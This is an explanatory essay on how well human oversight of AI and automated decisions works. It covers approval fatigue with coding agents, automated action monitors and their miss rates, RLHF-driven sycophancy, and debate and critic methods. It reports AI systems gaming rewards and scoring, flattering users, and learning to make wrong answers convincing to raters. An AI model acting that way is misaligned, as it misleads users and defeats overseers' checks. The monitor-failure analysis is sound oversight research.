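An organisation that can't review everything can check a random sample. Suppose a fault affects one case in 1,000. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one faulty case is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 cases. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty cases they see, they need about 6,000 cases for the same chance of catching one. As a rule of thumb, the required sample is three divided by the share of cases in which reviewers would recognise a fault.

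At five minutes each, 3,000 checks take one reviewer about 31 working days. In that time, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day produces about 310 faulty ones, and the sample contains about three of them. Those three are enough to alert the organisation, which can then correct the cause and perhaps search its records for other people affected. Without such a search, the other 300 or so people get no help. Someone the system has wronged has about a one in 100 chance that a reviewer looks at their case, and a one in 200 chance that the reviewer recognises the fault.

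Reviewers find patterns more easily when they know where to look. A fault that affects 5% of a group making up 2% of all cases occurs once in 1,000 cases overall. To be likely to catch one instance, reviewers would need a random sample of about 3,000 cases, or just 59 if they sampled only that group. But somebody first has to suspect that the group is affected. Finding one instance also doesn't show how common the fault is, and comparing fault rates between groups takes much larger samples.

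### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Even when an organisation has a person decide every case, that person may spend almost no time on each. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims where the patient's diagnosis was not one for which Cigna accepted the test or treatment. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees.

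At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, but at five minutes each they would take 25,000, or about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that patients had already received the care in question.

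If the former employees are right, this is weak evidence that people can't keep up, because Cigna did not expect its doctors to try. The company had previously paid many small claims without review, since reviewing a claim could cost more than paying it. The algorithm let it deny such claims, still without reviewing them. Before adding one type of nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who appealed, a physician, got his $350 blood test covered only when an outside reviewer overruled two Cigna doctors seven months after the test.

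Cigna also allowed little time for decisions that did require judgement. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' organisation PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 that gave doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. Some doctors complained that they could not do a good job in that time.

### Why attention fails

More time per case helps only if reviewers use it. People watching for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. There is now a large amount of data on a similar problem with coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and carry out steps themselves, such as running commands or deleting files. Many ask the user's permission before a step that could do damage. Users who receive too many requests may stop reading them, which is known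 as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. Users are willing to disagree with Claude Code, as they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a permission request does.

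A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

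The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been more hurried from the start. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative to manual approval. Even so, the hit rate was so low that the true rate could be much higher and the review would still be unreliable.

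People do much better when threats are common and they know to look for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. The tasks and participants differ too much to attribute the whole gap to rarity, but the gap fits Epping and colleagues' finding that people miss a larger share of cancerous cells when these are rare.

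Many users admit that they don't read agents' permission requests closely. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners said they read them carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what approval would do, so even careful reading may not have been enough. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show the code inside the file.

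### How developers oversee software agents

Permission requests are only part of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents in their jobs, and found four forms of oversight:

- Before a task, developers restrict what the agent may do, for instance by listing things it must never delete.
- During planning, they agree on an approach with the agent and divide the work into small pieces.
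- While the agent works, they can watch it and interrupt.
- Afterwards, they review and test the code.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked, although "on the loop" oversight usually means doing so. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks finished too quickly to need watching. Developers also found that an agent could explain its reasoning confidently but incorrectly, and that redirecting it partway through a task often failed, so they had to start again.

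Most of the effort therefore went into reviewing finished code. This was slow because the developers had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change other parts, which they then had to reread. As shortcuts, they treated the agreed plan as a record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

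Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, and some developers still read every line of important code. But the interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss by using the shortcuts. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place in summer 2025. Longer tasks would make watching and reviewing harder.

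*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey of 203 developers, suggests that people who carefully review an agent's code can still miss harmful actions. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. A command can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code, so code review alone would not reveal the harm. Only 20% of developers logged or audited the agent's actions.

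Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did. These self-reports come from a sample that was not meant to be representative, and they don't show that awareness causes carelessness, but they cast doubt on whether warnings would make developers more careful.

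In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who also worked on the interview study, blame much of the problem on how developers design agents. Users have to pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each step and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than they can read them, so users start approving requests quickly and lose track of what it is doing. They also get less practice at the work itself, which makes them worse at judging requests over time.

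Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents to get more of them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired users accept. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened. The risk is plausible because research they cite found that people preferred chatbots that validated them and trusted those chatbots more.

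One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often while a longer plan is under way. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted it more often. These users may be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they worked this way, but the developers in the interview study rarely did.

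### Skills that fade without practice

The worry about lost practice goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline, leaving the operator least prepared to intervene when it matters most. In signal detection terms, a tired overseer may just need stronger evidence before objecting, which a break can help with. An overseer who has lost skill is less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a break won't restore that ability.

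The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. They compared only examinations performed without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648).

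The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, since the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But nobody assigned examinations at random to the two periods, so the patients may have differed. For example, if doctors began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the rest even if their skill hadn't declined. Three months of data from one country also can't show how far a decline would go or whether practice would reverse it.

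The study measured doctors' unaided work rather than their oversight of AI. Unaided skill still matters for oversight because doctors have to find any growth that the AI fails to mark, and the mammogram readers in the eye-tracking experiment were already bad at finding unmarked cancers. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, concludes that better AI can weaken oversight by taking over the work that gives overseers practice. It recommends that overseers regularly work without the system, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

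### Reviewing only the exceptions

Developers of coding agents increasingly ask people to review fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its coding agent works in a sandbox, a restricted workspace, and a second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. At five minutes per request, a person would need 60 hours to review all 720 and 15 minutes to review the three that reached the user.

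Review by exception can also make errors more common among the cases people see. An early version of Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 actions would contain ten dangerous ones. The monitor would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. About one in six of the actions a person reviewed would then be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000.

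The remaining two dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone looking at them. Finding such actions by sampling would be slow, because only about one approved action in 6,000 would be dangerous, and reviewers would have to check about 18,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. The 83% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

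In the experiment with 1,053 testers, a newer version of the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. More attentive reviewers might catch more, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, a human reviewer stopped harmful code that an AI model had submitted to a real software project.

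People should be most useful where they have information the monitor lacks, such as what they meant to authorise. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan's experiment suggests that asking users helps less than one might hope. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond their instructions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

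| Arrangement | Requests per person | Share of the seven unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or denied every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model passed on ten actions, including all seven | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

People were no stricter when they received fewer requests. Not every approval was a mistake, since many participants may have been glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Setting rules in advance had a weak effect. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some later participants were put in this group rather than assigned at random, so the comparison is less reliable.

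The 16 "never" rules, by contrast, blocked every unrequested action they covered, without needing anyone's attention at the time. Firm limits like these, or a sandbox, are the most direct way to deal with speed, because they stop an action before it happens. But tired users may remove them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. An organisation therefore has reason to set the most important limits itself.

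When a system makes decisions about people, its operator also has to choose which decisions can take effect without careful review. DWP automates only approvals of benefit advances and leaves refusals to its staff. Cigna let denials through in bulk without careful review, which left patients to find the errors. An insurer that can't afford to review a small claim properly could pay it, as Cigna once did, and bear the cost of any mistakes.

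## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. With language models, this problem starts during training, which relies partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. If those people prefer a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to give answers like it.

### How ratings train a model

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then ask raters to compare answers to the same prompt, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how much raters would probably like it. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from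 its earlier behaviour.

Developers use a reward model because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. In the most common version, if two answers score a and b, the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The score therefore predicts approval, which matches correctness only as far as raters can recognise a correct answer.

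### How approval turns into sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how it can arise. For example, a user might suggest a wrong answer to a question and add that they aren't sure. One candidate reply agrees and another corrects the mistake. A rater may prefer the agreeing reply because it feels more supportive, or because she shares the misconception. If enough raters do this, the reward model gives agreement a higher score, and the final stage of training makes the language model agree more often.

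Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In a simplified version of Shapira and colleagues' model, training multiplies the odds that the AI agrees by 1.5 to the power of β, where β measures how hard developers push for a high score. An AI that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 27% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 5.

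The same pressure reduces sycophancy where raters prefer the correction. To see which happens more often, Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing replies scored higher for roughly 30–40%. When the researchers then selected the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest.

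In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that users found embarrassingly flattering. OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users rated it well in trials. The company later withdrew the update.

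### Do models learn to fool their raters?

Training on approval may teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing, which would be a more serious problem than flattery, since flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge a model's answers about long passages, with three minutes for each answer. They also asked ten students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

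| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model based on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, with a reward model based on ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' own accuracy. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, and the code was harder to read.

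These results are weaker than they look, though they became a standard example of how RLHF can go wrong. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment's code. It cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions could no longer be answered from them, and it gave the reward model no passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the easiest way to raise its score was to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and some smaller fixes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

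The researchers who reran the study did not use human evaluators or repeat the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable thing to study, but the original paper did not mention it. The rerun suggests that training on approval can make a model more accurate when the model and its judge can both see the evidence. Neither version tested the case that matters most for advanced AI, in which the model can work out the right answer but its judge can't check it.

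### Critiques that point to the error

Scalable oversight refers to methods, often AI-assisted, for supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check. Many rely on the fact that confirming a mistake can be easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never have found a bug in a long program may recognise it once someone points to the line.

A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that one early critic, CriticGPT, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Critics sometimes invent faults, so the reviewer has to be able to reject a bad critique.

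In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critique helps judges, using weaker AI models in place of people. A stronger model solved programming and logic problems, and the judge decided whether each solution was correct. Judges who read only the solver's defence accepted too many wrong solutions. Adding a critic improved judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

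In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. These judges also checked the solutions less often when they had a critique to read, which resembles automation bias in people. Five pairs are too few to establish this explanation, and the study only used problems whose answers a program could verify. But if the explanation holds for people too, a reviewer who can't follow a critique well enough to check it would gain little from it.

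### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still pick the honest side.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with people who had no expertise in the subjects, which included supersonic aviation and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

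So debate helped people correct themselves, but they still chose the false statement 42% of the time after reading a defence of the true one, and guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The debate group's accuracy also started unusually low, and chance could explain the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end. Pooling several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An organisation that replaced human judges with a cheap model could lose the benefit entirely.

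Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge instead of human raters. When the judge saw only the solutions, the scores it gave rose while the share of correct solutions eventually fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. The team then added a critic that was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held up as training continued after peaking at 74.7%.

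Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6%. Training against the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap, a modest gain of about two percentage points. The stability probably matters more, because where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop training.

The critic needed a limit of 150 words. In early trials without one, it learned to write at length and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Developers could correct this because, in mathematics, they could tell that the judge was failing. Human judges also have weaknesses, and a critic trained against them might learn to exploit some that nobody has thought to guard against.

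### Weak teachers and strong students

People may also be able to train a model well without recognising its best work. Researchers study this by training a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, which stands in for the human supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the 2023 result that started this line of work. A GPT-4-level model trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model outperformed its teacher and recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. A likely reason is that the stronger model already had much of the relevant knowledge and mainly learned from the labels which task to perform.

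The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers, from 0 if it does no better than its teacher to 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining existing methods on a pair of small models and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

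That is close to a perfect score, but The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the scoring in ways its researchers didn't expect, and it now sees designing good evaluations as the main bottleneck. The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers had correct answers to score them against, which a supervisor doesn't have when her student has truly surpassed her.

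Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a strong student trained on a weaker teacher's labels improves at first, then levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. Random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, but the student learns consistent mistakes as if they were part of the task. If human raters consistently reward flattery, for example, a stronger student may learn to flatter better.

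### When the assistants make the same mistakes

Critiques and debates use AI to check AI, so they work badly if the models miss the same errors. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both solver and critic. Even with a strong incentive to object, such a critic may miss a flaw that it would have introduced itself.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models often make similar errors, and more so as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This complicates scalable oversight because the models good enough to check others are also the most likely to share their mistakes.

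Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten AI judges and found that errors overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so ten judges at 0.21 are worth three or four. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, counting every vote as independent made one system look significantly better, while a test that allowed for the overlap found no significant difference.

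The overlap in errors can be much larger. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. One of them was GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Switching to a different kind of AI judge may not reduce the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make such decisions, and the two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases.

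AI checking can still help. At a correlation of 0.21, a second model will catch many of the first one's errors, and Elasky and colleagues' better critics did. A person has good reason to look more closely when models disagree, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

### When the experts' answers are wrong

People usually supply the answer keys for such measurements, and on difficult work they may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without hints but with internet access, solved 49 of them for an average of under $3 each.

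Astra seemed to do worse at first because the researchers marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. A reviewer who relied on the original answer key would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and an evaluator using the same key would have counted this as catching errors.

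Faulty answer keys are common in physics tests for AI. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine questions that a leading model seemed unable to solve. In three sets of questions drawn from public sources, such as textbook exercises and exams, only four of 152 apparent failures were the model's errors. The other 148 came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or grading software, which often failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

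The physicists in both studies could still judge the model's work. They had overlooked mistakes on their own but could confirm them once a different answer made them look again, which is how a good critique is supposed to work. However, they could do the calculations themselves. Both studies also focused on cases where the model disagreed with the answer key, so they could easily miss mistakes that the two shared. Some of the specialists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, which makes such shared mistakes more likely.

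### Facts and values

People can tell that some work is correct without being able to do it themselves. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If a proof passes, nobody has to follow the argument to trust the result. Someone does have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is usually far easier than proving it. Chandra and colleagues point out that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and that some of the people prompting them had no formal mathematical expertise.

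Software tests offer less certainty because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include, but when a test rewards a wrong program, developers can add the missing case. Shapira and colleagues contrast such faults in test design with rewards learned from preferences, where a reward model that favours flattery may be accurately reproducing what its raters prefer.

No proof or test can establish whether an answer is too blunt for a grieving user, or how much privacy to give up for safety. Raters' preferences are the standard on such questions, so it matters how firm those preferences are. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. AI judges were not a safe substitute, because they noticed swaps mainly by matching text and missed more than half once Wu removed their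 earlier reasoning from view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content had received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests that people often have no real preference between routine answers.

This doesn't mean that people lack firm values, since Wu's participants were comparing unfamiliar texts and may have cared little about the outcome. But reward model training uses careless choices and deeply held ones as the same kind of evidence. Debate could help people think through a value question by raising consequences they had overlooked, but researchers could not score the result as Carro and colleagues did, because neither side would be defending a statement known to be true.

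Many real questions require judging both facts and values. If a patient asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, a doctor can check the survival rates it gives, but only the patient can decide whether a longer life is worth months of painful recovery. If a rater only says which answer she prefers, developers can't tell whether she found its facts more accurate or its priorities more appealing. Surveying the wider public, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, tells developers about a broader range of values, but it doesn't make anyone better at checking facts such as survival rates.

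## What makes human oversight work better?

Reviewers often give up a correct judgement once they see a machine's answer, so one popular remedy is to have them judge first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians, who worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's view and could revise. In both groups, the AI could also list where its view differed from the physician's, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

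Physicians who saw the AI's output before making their own judgment scored 85%. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the output. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. The heart-sound trial also found no benefit from judging first.

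Neither result settles which order is better for oversight. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, so any arrangement that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores, and nobody planted errors to see whether physicians would catch them. In a previous trial with the same cases, access to GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but their physicians' greater familiarity with AI may also have contributed. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the previous trial.

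The earlier finding that an AI repeats more of a clinician's diagnoses when it answers second also comes from this trial. For next steps, the AI's list included all of the physician's in 52% of sampled cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 24% when the AI had. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was explicitly told to disregard them, so an organisation that wants two independent opinions should record both before either side sees the other's.

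### Explanations, displays and nudges

Explaining a machine's advice can make human oversight better or worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a machine's advice. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple, easily read explanation, they chose less accurately. In other research it cites, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a reason to care, such as money. The explanations were simple in both cases, so simplicity alone can't account for the different results. Explanations may help mainly when they give people a quicker way to check the answer.

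A better display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a long record of an AI agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

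There is some evidence that showing people the system's confidence improves oversight. In the mammogram study, readers dismissed more false alarms when the AI gave those alarms low scores. But the study did not isolate the effect of the scores, and a high score can mislead people when the system is wrong.

Behavioural nudges steer people without restricting their choices, for instance by putting the recommended drug at the top of a list. Promising results from a pilot may not hold up in a full trial. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* reports that nudges in health records raised doctors' adherence to a guideline on diabetes in older adults by about five percentage points in a two-clinic pilot, but the full randomised trial found no effect. This is only indirect evidence about human oversight of AI, because the trial concerned prescribing.

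### Training, test errors and a second reviewer

Many organisations train overseers by explaining how a system works. The EDPS recommends also showing them cases the system got wrong. It cites research in which industrial process control trainees who had experienced failures were less prone to automation bias. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for general warnings, but it comes from a different kind of work. Training does not always prevent overseers from accepting bad advice, since the Pakistani physicians who accepted it from a chatbot had all completed 20 hours of training on AI.

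Planted test errors give overseers regular practice. In X-ray security screening, software called Threat Image Projection inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and tells the operator immediately whether they caught them. Organisations could plant wrong AI outputs in the same way, as long as staff remove them before they take effect. If a system errs in 2% of cases, adding 50 planted errors to every 1,000 real cases raises the share of errors to almost 7%. People are less likely to miss things that appear more often, so this might keep reviewers alert. It also lets an organisation measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The EDPS recommends the idea by analogy with security screening, but the analogy doesn't show that it works for AI oversight.

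Test errors also provide more reliable feedback than ordinary outcomes. The physicians who treated fictitious patients saw an outcome after every decision and still believed the AI's meaningless labels, because their own choices had shaped the outcomes. An organisation that plants an error knows the right answer whatever the reviewer does.

A second reviewer can work in sequence, checking the first one's decision, or in parallel, without seeing it. Parallel review takes as much work but keeps the first opinion from influencing the second. Breast screening offers some evidence on whether the second reviewer has to be a person. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The margin of error ran from no difference to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists,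 a difference that chance could explain. These figures cover only the cancers found, so they don't measure how much radiologists help by dismissing false alarms.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Selective referral saves reviewers' time by letting a system handle the cases it is confident about. Developers can train a system to decide when to refer, or they can use its uncertainty. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two and found the second promising. It works like this:

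1. For each case, the system estimates the probability of each possible answer, such as 95% "entitled" and 5% "not entitled".
2. Software converts the probabilities into an uncertainty score. A common choice is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 for an even split between two answers, about 0.29 for 95% against 5%, and 0 for certainty.
3. The organisation tries different thresholds on past cases with known answers. It chooses one that leaves few errors among the automated cases and gives staff a manageable number of referrals.
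4. Cases above the threshold go to a person, and the system decides the rest.
5. Staff check a random sample of the automated cases to see whether the threshold still works.

The procedure relies on calibration. A system is well calibrated if it is right in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Take the earlier example of a system that makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and refers 1,000 of the cases to a reviewer, who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 5% of right ones. The error formula gives very different results depending on which cases the system refers:

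| Which cases the system refers | Errors among the 1,000 referred | Corrected | Newly introduced | Errors left in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those it is most likely to get wrong | 100 | 60 | 45 | 185 |
| A selection no better than random | 20 | 12 | 49 | 237 |
| Mostly those it gets right | 10 | 6 | 50 | 244 |

In the last row, 190 errors take effect without anyone looking at them. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but she spends her time on cases that were almost all correct already, and the organisation would make fewer errors without her.

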